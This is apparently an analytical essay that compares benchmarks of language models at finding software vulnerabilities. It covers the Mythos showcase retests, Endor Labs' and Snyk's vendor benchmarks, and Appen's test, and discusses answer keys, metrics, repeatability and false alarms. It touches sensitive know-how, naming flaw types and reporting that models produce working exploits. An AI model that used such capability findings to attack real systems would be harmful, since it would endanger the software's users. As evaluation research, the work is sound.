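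Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test on patched code, because a reader had given GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort ran both versions up to three times per model. Every model found the flaw in the old version in every run. On the repaired version, GPT-OSS-120b correctly answered that the code was safe in all three runs, Qwen3 32B in two and Codestral in one. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong in every run, and Gemma 4 was wrong in its only run. In total, 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired version were false alarms. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored the same as GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, so eight out of eight is weak evidence that most of these models understood the flaw. Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably encouraged them to report something.

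Fort also tested more than 25 models on an easier question, using a short Java program from OWASP's test suite. The program looks like it puts user input into a database query, but it discards that input first, so an attacker can't exploit it. Fort saw "something close to inverse scaling", with small models beating large ones. For example, GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 followed the data correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the whole GPT-4.1 family did not.

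The full results are more mixed than that. Two large models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right in all three of their runs. Three small models, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were wrong, and GPT-OSS-120b failed although the smaller GPT-OSS model passed. Fort had begun the test in May 2025, so the results also mix several generations of models. Results from one snippet, usually run once per model, can show that ability is uneven but not that it declines as models get larger.

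### The whole file, without hints

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models by giving them the whole affected file and a prompt like "find the vulnerability in this file". Each model ran eight times on each flaw. The table counts the runs in which the model named the right function, either as its main finding or lower in its answer.

| Model | FreeBSD, main finding | FreeBSD, lower down | OpenBSD, main finding | OpenBSD, lower down |
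|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find either flaw without "extremely revealing hints". That conclusion depends partly on the scoring. For full marks on FreeBSD, a model had to make the right function its main finding and also work out the size of the overflow, which depends on a limit set elsewhere in the code. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven runs, but only after proposing something else. Counting any mention of the right function would have raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 7 on FreeBSD and Qwen from 1 to 8 on OpenBSD. That would be too generous, since a model can name a function without explaining what is wrong with it, but Semgrep's conclusion leaves out a good deal of partial success.

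Semgrep then gave the models only the flawed function, without AISLE's hints. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD mechanism in all eight runs, which Semgrep's scale still counts as partial. Semgrep writes that all three flagship models identified the nature of the bug, so Fort would probably have given them a tick. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave at least two of the three conditions every time and all three once, while Gemini missed in every run. (Semgrep's text says DeepSeek R1 got nothing right on the FreeBSD function, but its run-by-run results credit the model in four runs. The text seems to repeat the whole-file figures.)

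Semgrep and AISLE got fairly similar results on a marked function but described them differently. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* repeats the more negative description, citing the function test as one that the models "still mostly failed". Semgrep also concluded that conventional analysis should pick the targets before a model looks at them, which suits its business because its own product works that way.

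Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same flaws, using an open-source coding agent. The model first planned how to divide the file into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could read the rest of the code for context. Nobody told the agents which chunk mattered. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, though it had completely missed it eight times in Semgrep's test, which used a bare prompt on the whole file. GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD flaw.

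The same model on the same code can therefore go from never finding a bug to finding it in every run when the harness divides the reading among agents. But Vidoc Security gives no count of false alarms, and its plan for the FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, so each run used 42 agents that could each raise one. The company also sells a product that validates and prioritises findings, which it names as the remaining hard problems.

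David and Gervais (2026), of University College London, got much lower rates in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the file containing each of six flaws linked to Mythos, with tools for reading code and no hints about the flaw. Each model had three attempts per flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts succeeded, four of them on the FreeBSD flaw, and no model found the OpenBSD one.

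GPT-5.5 had five of the successes, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 had one and Kimi K2 had none. The identifier printed for the Claude model belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so its result is probably weak evidence about Opus 4.7. An agent submitted one finding, which counted only if it was the flaw assigned to that task. GPT-5.5 once reported a different Mythos bug in the same file, which David and Gervais included in a separate count of distinct bugs but not as a success. In Fort's earlier test, Kimi K2 found the FreeBSD flaw every time it was given the function. Here it had to search the file, and it proposed other flaws nearby but never the right one.

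A programmer who blogs under the title "I've done some things" tested a wider range of models in *Will It Mythos?* (2026). The test used nine flaws that Anthropic credits to Mythos, with the code as it was before each fix. The models got only the name of the flawed file as a hint, but could read the rest of the project. Most ran once per flaw in a minimal harness, while Claude models ran in Claude Code. In earlier trials, no model had done better in a full coding agent than in the minimal harness, and a couple had done worse.

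The best complete results were 4 out of 9, for models that included GPT-5.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo. GPT-5.5 Pro ranked above them with 50%, but only because it found two of the first four cases and then ran out of its $100 budget. The 95% Wilson intervals are 15% to 85% for 2 out of 4 and 19% to 73% for 4 out of 9, so the ranking at the top is weak evidence of which model is better. A Gemma 4 model also found four, helped by extra attempts after its server software crashed. The programmer warns that the test "is not proof of anything".

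### Many files at once

AISLE still had to show that cheap models could find flaws without someone first picking out the right function. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that sends every file to a cheap model instead of choosing targets. The model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. A second request searches for flaws, using a prompt tuned to common memory errors in C. Several rounds of review are then meant to remove mistaken findings. The default model is GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest and cheapest in OpenAI's range at the time.

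As a check, Fort used the scanner to run six models three times each on the flawed 1,653-line FreeBSD file and on the repaired version. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed file and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired one. Three of the models (GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B) had also been in AISLE's earlier test. Given the marked function in that test, they had found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs but cleared the repaired code in only 5 of 9. With the scanner, they found it in 6 of 9 and cleared the repaired code in 8 of 9. The scanner therefore missed the flaw more often but raised far fewer false alarms about it. The check did not count false reports of other flaws in the repaired file.

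Fort does not report replaying the OpenBSD flaw, which would have been the harder test. He tried 15 flaws that AISLE had found in the encryption library OpenSSL and presents the one the models detected most reliably. He expects this simple scanner to miss most of the others.

Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE looked closely at the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several real bugs, one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. Another was a memory error that had been in the code for about 26 years, and FreeBSD's security team was still investigating how serious it was. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost under $100.

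This is better evidence for AISLE's thesis than the marked function, because the models found new flaws in a full codebase. It doesn't show that they would have found the FreeBSD showcase flaw that way. Fort argues that the scanner treats each file separately, so scanning any directory that contains the flawed file would give the same result. That is true of detection, but people read only the top 30 to 40 of several hundred findings, and Fort doesn't say where the showcase flaw would have ranked. He also compares the low price with the tens of thousands of dollars that Anthropic quoted, but Anthropic's figures covered long searches for unknown flaws, and this part of AISLE's work replayed a known one.

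A security researcher outside AISLE, who teaches a course on such pipelines, tested AISLE's scanner for clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*. The test covered about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw and used two models small enough to run on a home computer. Both models had found the flaw when given only the file that contains it, but both seemed to miss it across the 50 files. Gemma 4 31B noticed the right function but described a safety check that isn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b reported the flaw, but its three rounds of review came out as uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the scanner dropped it.

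These misses were mostly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated Gemma's scan of that file, Gemma found the flaw all 17 times. GPT-OSS-20b's report passed review in 11 of 14 further tries. False alarms were a more persistent problem. The scanner had marked 30 findings from Gemma's original run as valid, but when clearbluejar checked them against the source, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the showcase flaw. Even if that run had found the showcase flaw, it would have been one entry in a list of mostly false reports.

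To shorten the list, clearbluejar had the same model check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This cut the 30 findings to 5. When clearbluejar fed in the showcase flaw separately, the check kept it five times out of five. But clearbluejar describes the 5 remaining findings as reachable code whose lengths were already limited, so the check may have removed the one real defect along with the false alarms.

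A developer who also found AISLE's examples too narrow tested 15 models on a full repository of about 2,000 files in *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities*. The models looked for a different kind of flaw, a secret key that the application sent to users' browsers and that the server accepted as proof that a request came from a trusted service. Eleven models traced it fully. Claude Haiku 4.5 found it in all three runs but never made it the main finding, putting generic advice about settings and encryption first. However, the prompt also narrowed the search by listing a few topics to focus on, including secrets exposed to the browser.

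### What each design can support

| Test | What the model got | Hints | Runs per model | Patched code | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, marked function | One function | Where the data came from; number wraparound | 1, then up to 3 | Yes, FreeBSD | The model can recognise a flaw that someone has already located |
| Semgrep | One file, then one function | Only that a flaw exists | 8 | No | The model needs little help within the right file |
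| Vidoc Security | One file, which the model divides | None | 3 | No | Dividing the file makes the flaw easier to find |
| David and Gervais | One or two files | General flaw types | 3 | No | The model's best guess in the right file is often the known flaw |
| *Will It Mythos?* | One file, with the project readable | None | 1 | No | The model can find varied flaws in the right file |
| Fort, scanner replay | One file | Prompt tuned to memory errors | 3 | Yes | The scanner can tell this flaw from its fix |
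| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Same scanner prompt | 1, then repeats on the flawed file | Yes, in a separate test | The flaw stands out among the false alarms |
| *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities* | Repository of about 2,000 files | Topics to focus on | 1 or 3 | No | The model can find the flaw and see that it matters most |

Recognising a flaw in a marked function is weak evidence that a model can search a whole codebase, because a search gives it many more chances to be wrong. A scanner that raised one false alarm per hundred files would produce 350 across the FreeBSD kernel. The replays don't include that many clean files, so a model that reports everything does well on them. AISLE argues that a good harness would narrow the search before the model reads anything. This is reasonable, but then the test has to include the harness, as the kernel scan did.

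A failed bare prompt is equally limited evidence. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs, but the 95% Wilson interval still allows a success rate of up to 32%. If a model finds a flaw in one run out of ten, eight runs will all miss it 43% of the time, while fifty runs will almost certainly find it at least once. Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times. None of the retests searched on a comparable scale, so they can't show whether a miss came from a weaker model or a shorter search.

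The choice of flaws also favours Mythos. Every showcase flaw is in these tests because Mythos found it, so Mythos starts with a perfect score. An equally good model that tended to find different flaws would look worse. To correct for this, someone would have to run Mythos on flaws that other models found first.

None of the retests ran Mythos itself, but a few companies with access have compared it with other models. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran other frontier models in the same harness and reported that they found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs". The security company XBOW found a larger gap. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos clearly beat GPT-5.5 in XBOW's tests when both had to work from source code alone. The essay also notes that AISLE's scanner had rediscovered only the easier of the two showcase flaws.

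None of these retests measured the ability to exploit flaws, so even rediscovering every bug would reproduce only part of what Anthropic had reported. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* finds a big jump in that ability with Mythos. In an experiment on known Firefox flaws, Carlini and colleagues got two working exploits from Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts and 181 from Mythos.

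## Endor Labs and Snyk: answer keys built from the vendor's own findings

Like the tests built on Mythos's showcase flaws, two benchmarks from June 2026 have answer keys that depend on what one of the tested systems found. In both benchmarks, that system was the tester's own product. Snyk used its scanner's findings as the whole answer key. Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing source code, built its key from the confirmed findings of seven tools, including its own. Endor Labs' method is much easier to defend, and most doubts about its result concern something other than the answer key.

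### Endor Labs' pooled key

In *Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST*, Johnson and Durieux (2026) tested the company's AI scanner on eight open-source projects in Java, Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, C# and Go. Some were practice targets with deliberate flaws, and others resembled ordinary applications. They compared the scanner with four rule-based scanners (Semgrep's open-source version, OpenGrep, Bearer and CodeQL) and two AI systems prompted to look for vulnerabilities (Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5).

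To make the answer key, Endor Labs' researchers gathered every tool's correct findings, merged the duplicates by hand, added flaws from their own manual review and verified each entry. The company's scanner found 192 of these flaws. Johnson and Durieux report that this was 2.6 times as many as Claude found, 3.5 times as many as Codex and 2.4 times as many as Semgrep. The scanner alone found 63 of the 192, and Claude had the second-highest number of unique findings, with 18.

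Johnson and Durieux report only some of the scores. For their own scanner, they give recall (0.435) and F1 (0.465) but not precision. For Claude and Codex, they give precision (0.718 and 0.859) but not recall. They say they scored each tool only on the languages and projects it supports, so the denominators differ, but they don't report them.

The printed figures are enough to estimate most of the missing ones. If 192 flaws were 43.5% of the key, the key had about 441. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the scanner's precision:

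P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.465 × 0.435 / (0.870 − 0.465) ≈ 0.50

About half of its reports were therefore false. Johnson and Durieux also say their scanner raised about 60% fewer false alarms than Semgrep and OpenGrep, which each raised over 460. That works out to about 184 false alarms and a precision of 0.51, which supports the estimate.

In the table, ≈ marks an estimate, and a dash means the printed figures don't allow one.

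| Tool | Real flaws found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs AI SAST | 192 | ≈192 | ≈0.50 | 0.435 | 0.465 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ≈74 | ≈29 | 0.718 | ≈0.17 | ≈0.27 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | ≈55 | ≈9 | 0.859 | ≈0.12 | ≈0.22 |
| Semgrep, open-source | ≈80 | Over 460 | About 0.15 | ≈0.18 | ≈0.16 |
| CodeQL | – | – | – | 0.211 | – |

The estimated recalls assume that each tool was scored against the full answer key. This is likely for Claude and Codex, since a general-purpose model can read all six languages, but less certain for the rule-based scanners. CodeQL's recall of 0.211 would mean it found 93 of the 441 flaws, more than Semgrep, but it may have found fewer than Semgrep if it was scored against only part of the key.

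The missing precision figure matters to a buyer. Johnson and Durieux correctly describe their scanner as far less noisy than the pattern-based tools, but it was much noisier than either model. Compared with Claude, it found about 118 more real flaws and raised about 163 more false alarms. Many security teams would accept that trade, but a team with one person to read the reports might prefer Codex's 64 findings, of which 55 were real.

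Johnson and Durieux also give no breakdown by severity for Claude or Codex, so it is unclear whether the two models missed mostly minor flaws or serious ones. The scanner found 72 high-severity flaws, against 17 for the best traditional tool, but its lead on critical flaws was only 46 to 38.

### How pooling affects the scores

Pooling comes from research on search engines, where nobody can read half a million documents to find every relevant one. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how pooling works at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The organisers combine the top results from many search systems, people judge each document in this pool, and everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

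The 63 flaws in Endor Labs' pool that only its own scanner found make the answer key longer and so lower every other tool's recall. Without them, Claude's recall would rise from about 17% to 20%, and Endor Labs' would fall from 43.5% to about 34%. But dropping only those 63 would be unfair to Endor Labs, because the key would still include 18 flaws that only Claude found. The table shows several ways of handling these unique findings. All the figures except the first 43.5% are estimates.

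| Flaws counted | Endor Labs' recall | Claude's recall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 441 | 43.5% | 16.8% | 2.6 |
| Without Endor Labs' 63 | 34.1% | 19.6% | 1.7 |
| Without Endor Labs' 63 or Claude's 18 | 35.8% | 15.6% | 2.3 |
| Each tool scored without its own unique findings | 34.1% | 13.2% | 2.6 |

The last row applies a check that TREC researchers use on their own pools. They remove the items that only one participant found, score that participant again and see how much the score changes. Here both tools lose about a fifth of their recall, and the ratio between them stays the same. By this test, the pool does not favour Endor Labs over Claude.

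Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* why a longer key doesn't change how systems rank. On any one search query, every system's recall has the same denominator, so the system that found the most relevant documents always ranks first. The same holds for code if the tools face the same key. Adding a flaw that Claude missed lowers Claude's recall, but the ratio of 192 to 74 stays at 2.6 however long the key gets. The comparison depends on whether the 63 extra flaws are real.

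At least some of them probably are. Johnson and Durieux describe two of the flaws their scanner reported:

- In Shopizer, an e-commerce platform, an IDOR in the code for deleting product images lets merchants remove pictures from each other's shops.
- In WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable teaching application, a login check counts the answers to security questions and rejects wrong ones, but it never requires the questions to be the right ones. An attacker can send two made-up questions and get through. Johnson and Durieux say no other tool caught this one.

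Both flaws depend on what the program is supposed to do, which a fixed rule can rarely express. If the answer key excluded every flaw that only one tool found, it would leave out many like these, and a tool would get no credit for finding what the others missed. Even if all 63 were false, Endor Labs' scanner would still have found 129 real flaws, compared with Claude's 74.

(The post's third example, a flaw in a library by Anthropic called buffa, has a CVE and so is well documented. But buffa is written in Rust, which isn't one of the six languages in the benchmark, so the flaw is probably not among the 192.)

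The verification is the weaker point, because Endor Labs' own researchers decided which findings were real, and Johnson and Durieux don't mention hiding from them which tool had produced each finding. Voorhees and colleagues point out that TREC's assessors don't know which system retrieved a document, so they can't systematically favour one. Endor Labs' scanner also supplies the data flow and call path behind each confirmed finding, which could make its findings easier to confirm than a model's shorter report of an equally real flaw.

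Ordinary disagreement between judges would matter less than leniency towards one system, because errors that affect every system about equally tend to cancel out. Nelson and colleagues had two language models judge the same 18,870 documents. The judges disagreed on 27% of them, but their rankings of the 11 search systems had a correlation of 0.89.

A pooled key is also less fair to tools that were not in the pool. If Endor Labs had built its key without Claude and then scored Claude against it without checking the new findings, Claude's 18 unique flaws would have counted as false alarms, and its precision would have fallen from about 72% to 54%. Nelson and colleagues ran an equivalent test on search systems by leaving out one family at a time. This reversed 19 pairwise rankings across four datasets, and judging the new documents corrected all 19. Johnson and Durieux had no access to Mythos-class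 models, so anyone who now runs one on the eight projects will have to check each new finding before scoring it.

Some pools are reliable without this. Voorhees and colleagues had assessors judge 3,842 more documents from a 1999 TREC collection, retrieved partly by modern neural systems. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of the systems barely changed. But that pool combined 71 sets of results from 41 groups, including some from searches that people had refined by hand. Endor Labs pooled results from seven tools, two of which probably find much the same flaws, because OpenGrep began as a copy of Semgrep's scanner. A third of Endor Labs' findings were unique to its scanner, so the eight projects probably contain many more flaws that no tool reported. If so, every tool's true recall is lower than its score.

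### Models inside the scanner and out

Endor Labs presents the result as a win over frontier models, but its scanner runs on frontier models itself. In October 2026 Endor Labs' *Your model, our analysis* announced that customers could send the scanner's AI requests through their own OpenAI or Gemini accounts. The scanner builds a map of the code and how data moves through it, then triages every function and analyses the interesting ones in depth. Stiefel (2026), in *Endor Labs Named a Representative Vendor in the 2026 Gartner® Innovation Insight*, adds that a more capable model double-checks the possible vulnerabilities. The benchmark therefore compares models working within this multi-step process with models that got only a prompt. Johnson and Durieux publish neither the prompt nor the names of the models in their scanner.

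Stiefel cites the 192 flaws as evidence that the harness matters more than the model. To show that, Endor Labs would have to run the same model with and without its harness, as Semgrep did in July. Stiefel also leaves out the caveat about Mythos-class models and says the comparison was with "the strongest frontier model".

Endor Labs' explanation is still plausible. On a large Java codebase, the company found that Claude and Codex looked at less than 10% of the security-relevant code. Semgrep had also said that models overlook endpoints, although both companies sell a harness designed to solve this problem.

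The number of runs could also affect the results. Johnson and Durieux ran the AI tools several times and "report the aggregate", without saying how many times or whether the aggregate is an average or a combined list. It may be a combined list, because the precision figures match whole-number counts (74 of 103 for Claude and 55 of 64 for Codex). If so, each extra run could add both real flaws and false alarms, and a tool that got more runs would have an advantage in recall.

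*The real test of AI-native code analysis* (Stiefel, 2026), published in August, advised buyers to ask vendors how they measure precision and recall, and "can we reproduce the benchmark?" Buyers can't reproduce Endor Labs' own benchmark, because the post about it doesn't include the answer key, the prompts or the raw findings. Two weeks before Stiefel's article, *AI SAST* (Johnson, 2026), a page promoting a white paper, repeated the figure of 192 without giving the scanner's precision.

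### Snyk's scanner as the answer key

Snyk built its key from the output of its own scanner alone, using the 44 findings that Snyk Code reported on ten small JavaScript applications. Because the scanner gives the same output every time, it matched the key exactly and scored 100% on recall, precision and F1. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* calls the measure "Snyk-reference F1", describes the key as circular if treated as the truth, and warns that a model with a lower score might do better on an independent key. But its list of highlights still includes the best model's "24.6-point gap" to the scanner, which a model could close only by matching Snyk's findings exactly.

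The test used five configurations of Anthropic models, which differed in model and reasoning effort. Each ran in Claude Code with the same short prompt asking for a security audit, and could read the project files but not the answer key. The scanner was a sixth configuration. Each configuration ran five times on each of ten applications, for a total of 300 runs.

| Configuration | F1 | Recall | Precision | Cost per run |
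|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 Medium | 75.4% | 68.0% | 91.5% | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 75.2% | 68.2% | 89.8% | $0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Max | 68.8% | 71.4% | 69.6% | $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 67.4% | 80.9% | 62.6% | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 High | 64.9% | 81.3% | 58.6% | $0.13 |

The matching rule was lenient because it required findings to match only on type, not on file or line. Snyk expects a stricter rule would lower the models' scores.

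The key itself put the models at a disadvantage because it was based on Snyk's rules for what counts as a vulnerability. Opus 4.6 Medium found every command injection, SQL injection and hardcoded password in the key. It found only 8% of the missing resource limits and none of the unencrypted connections, while Sonnet 4.6 Medium found 48% and 80%. Reviewers would disagree about whether to report a small application that doesn't limit how many requests a user can send. Snyk Code has a rule for it, so a model that didn't report it lost recall. Human experts wrote Appen's key, and they might have counted different things as vulnerabilities.

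Pellew and Raza also tested Snyk Code against a key that Snyk didn't write. On their hand-labelled Python applications, its recall was 16.7% and its precision 28.2%. They work for a competitor, and they used a different language and a stricter matching rule, so their result doesn't correct Snyk's 100%. It does suggest that a perfect score on a vendor's own key is weak evidence of accuracy.

Some of the misses can't be explained by a difference of opinion. The largest application, a to-do list with file uploads, had fewer than 400 lines of JavaScript in its three main files. The best model on it, Opus 4.6 High, scored an F1 of 40.0%. In all five runs, it missed every path traversal flaw (one that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder) in the key. Snyk found that models would report one example of a mistake but fail to list the other places where it occurred. Conventional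 scanners are good at listing such repeats.

### Two findings that counted as wrong

Two of the models' findings show why it is hard to score a finding that isn't in the answer key. Both were reports of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. All five configurations reported both in every run, 25 out of 25. Neither was in Snyk's key, so both counted against precision.

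In the first application, the code builds a query by pasting in a username from the web request and passes the result to a function called dbQuery. This is how a SQL injection normally looks. But dbQuery only prints the text and returns an empty list. There is no database, so there is nothing to attack, and Snyk Code was right to say nothing. (A human reviewer might still have flagged it, since the code would become dangerous as soon as someone connected a real database.)

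The second application deletes a to-do item by pasting the item's number into a database command. This time the database is real and the command runs. Snyk accepts that its scanner probably missed a real flaw and says it is using the result to improve the product.

The scoring treated these two findings identically. With a pooled key like Endor Labs', a person would have read both, rejected the first and added the second to the key. Snyk Code would also have lost its perfect recall.

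### The more expensive model

Snyk reports that Opus 4.7 Max cost 5.7 times as much as Opus 4.6 Medium but scored lower, 68.8% against 75.4%. Opus 4.7 Max found more of the flaws listed in the answer key, but it also reported far more findings that weren't in the key, which lowered its precision and therefore its score. Snyk didn't check how many of those extra findings were real.

The gap also seems to depend on how Snyk averaged the results. Opus 4.6 Medium matched the same 25 of the 44 flaws in every run, or 57%, but its printed recall is 68%. Snyk probably calculated recall for each application and then averaged, so an application with one or two flaws counted as much as the to-do list where the models struggled. Counting all 44 flaws equally would give Opus 4.6 Medium an F1 of about 68%. For Opus 4.7 Max, the printed counts only narrow it to between about 61% and 72%. By these estimates,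 Opus 4.7 Max might have come out ahead, though it would still have been poor value at nearly six times the price.

### Do the same findings come back?

Snyk designed the benchmark mainly to measure repeatability, which depends less on whether the answer key is right. The table counts the distinct findings each configuration made over its five runs.

| Configuration | Matched, in all five runs | Unmatched, total | Unmatched, in all five runs | Unmatched, in one run only |
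|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 of 25 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 25 of 26 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 26 of 35 | 36 | 6 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 29 of 36 | 60 | 5 | 37 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 29 of 36 | 54 | 5 | 25 |
| All | 134 of 158 | 161 | 22 | 80 |

When a model found a flaw listed in the answer key, it usually found it in every run (134 of 158 cases, or 85%). Of the findings that didn't match the key, half appeared in only one of five identical runs, and only 14% appeared in all five. A developer who scans the same code twice could therefore get noticeably different lists. The amount of variation depends on the model, since the two Opus 4.6 configurations together produced only one of the 80 findings that appeared once.

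The contrast between matched and unmatched findings is probably smaller than it looks, because Snyk measured them differently. Snyk counted a matched finding as recurring if the model reported the same type of flaw again at any location, but counted an unmatched finding as recurring only if the type, file and line were all the same. If a model reported the same unmatched flaw at line 40 in one run and line 43 in the next, Snyk would have counted two one-off findings.

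Repeating a scan removes random mistakes, but a model that misreads a piece of code the same way every time will still look very reliable. If the models gave the same line each time, the two SQL findings account for ten of the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in all five runs (two for each configuration). Five of those ten are false, and the other five are probably real.

Studies unrelated to Snyk's key have found similar variation. In *The History Is the Detector*, a paper from IBM Research, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent scan ten times and got between 125 and 147 findings each time. The findings themselves varied more than these totals. The ten scans produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared every time and 55 only once, and no scan contained more than about 60% of them. The paper introduces a system that uses conventional analysis to choose where the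 model looks, and this result helps its case.

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had no scanner to promote when they wrote *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*. They gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with one known, exploitable flaw, and tried five prompts on each plugin, so each model had 20 chances to find a known flaw. They then repeated the whole test twice.

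| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Same result in all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 85% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 found 35% of the flaws in every round, but not always the same ones. It gave the same result in all three rounds for only 10 of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. Five of those 10 involved a plugin whose flaw no model ever found, so Qwen 3.5 was consistent on only five of the other 15. Gemini's 95% consistency also partly reflects missing the same flaws each time.

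The changes were large enough to affect the ranking. Claude came first in every round, but its lead over the runner-up went from 5 points to 20 and back to 5. MiniMax tied for second in the first round, tied for fourth in the next and was alone in second in the last. All three rounds used the same code and prompts.

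## Appen's 21-model test: rankings that reverse when the metric changes

In Appen's June 2026 benchmark of 21 models, the same answers produce different rankings depending on the metric. Claude Opus 4.8 comes first by recall but eighth by macro F1, which also penalises false alarms. None of the top five models by recall is in the top five by macro F1. The ranking also changed when Neef and colleagues repeated their WordPress test, but that was because the models gave different answers each time.

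### How Appen matches findings

The code comes from a suite of 104 small web applications that XBOW built with deliberate flaws. Each application hides a piece of text called a flag, and reading it proves that an attack worked. Appen used 41 of these applications and ignored the flags. Two experts independently annotated each application, and a third adjudicated and added flaws that both had missed. The resulting answer key lists 141 flaws, or about 3.4 per application.

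Every model got the same prompt and the source code. It had to return a structured list giving each finding's CWE number, location, severity and suggested fix. Fixed rules then compared the list with the key, with no language model involved. Appen counts a finding as correct only if it passes every gate that applies:

- It belongs to the same family of CWE types as the flaw in the key.
- It names the same file, although Appen relaxes this for some hardcoded passwords.
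- It names the same endpoint, if the flaw has one.
- It names the same function, if the annotators recorded one.

Each flaw can match only one finding, so a duplicate counts as a false alarm.

Appen compares families because experts can label the same flaw differently. In server-side template injection, for example, an attacker's text runs as part of a page template. Sinanan-Singh says a senior researcher could correctly label this CWE-94, the general entry for code injection, or CWE-1336, which is specific to templates. Under an exact rule, a model that found the flaw but chose the other number would be marked as having both raised a false alarm and missed a flaw. Switching between the two rules moves a model's F1 by at most 12 points. That could matter a lot, since GLM 5.2 led Opus 4.8 by 11 points in Semgrep's June test. Sinanan-Singh doesn't say which models the switch affects most.

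The gates can't determine what counts as a separate flaw. In one application, a PHP login form has a hidden field called isAdmin, and anyone who changes it to true gets the flag without a password. The key lists two flaws, the missing access control and the disclosure of the flag in the reply. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported only the first, so its recall on this application was 50%. A reviewer could reasonably have called the disclosure a consequence of the first flaw. Information disclosure is the largest family in the key, with 20 flaws and an average recall of 44%, but it is unclear how many of those flaws could also be considered consequences of another.

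The mix of flaws matters because recall varied widely by type. On average, the models found 87% of hardcoded secrets, which a text search can often catch, but only 29% of authorization bypasses and 18% of session-management flaws. An answer key with more access-control flaws would have lowered most models' scores and might have changed their ranking.

### The two rankings

| Place | By recall | By macro F1 |
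|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.3 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| 3 | GPT Codex | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
| 5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen |

Macro F1 is normally the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each group of test items. Sinanan-Singh doesn't define the groups. They are probably the applications, because Appen matches findings one application at a time, but they could be the families of flaws.

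The averaging method can change the score considerably. Suppose a model finds all nine flaws in one application, misses the only flaw in another and raises no false alarms. Its F1 is 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its macro F1 is 50%. Pooling all ten flaws gives an F1 of 95%. False alarms also lower macro F1 more when they occur in applications with few flaws. One false alarm lowers a perfect F1 to 67% if the application has one flaw, but only to 95% if it has nine.

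An invented example shows how two models can swap ranks when the metric changes. The answer key lists 10 flaws, all in one application, so the choice of average makes no difference. F2 and F3 are versions of F1 that give recall more weight.

| | Wordy model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 40 | 6 |
| Findings that match the key | 7 | 4 |
| Recall | 70% | 40% |
| Precision | 18% | 67% |
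| F1 | 28% | 50% |
| F2 | 44% | 43% |
| F3 | 54% | 42% |

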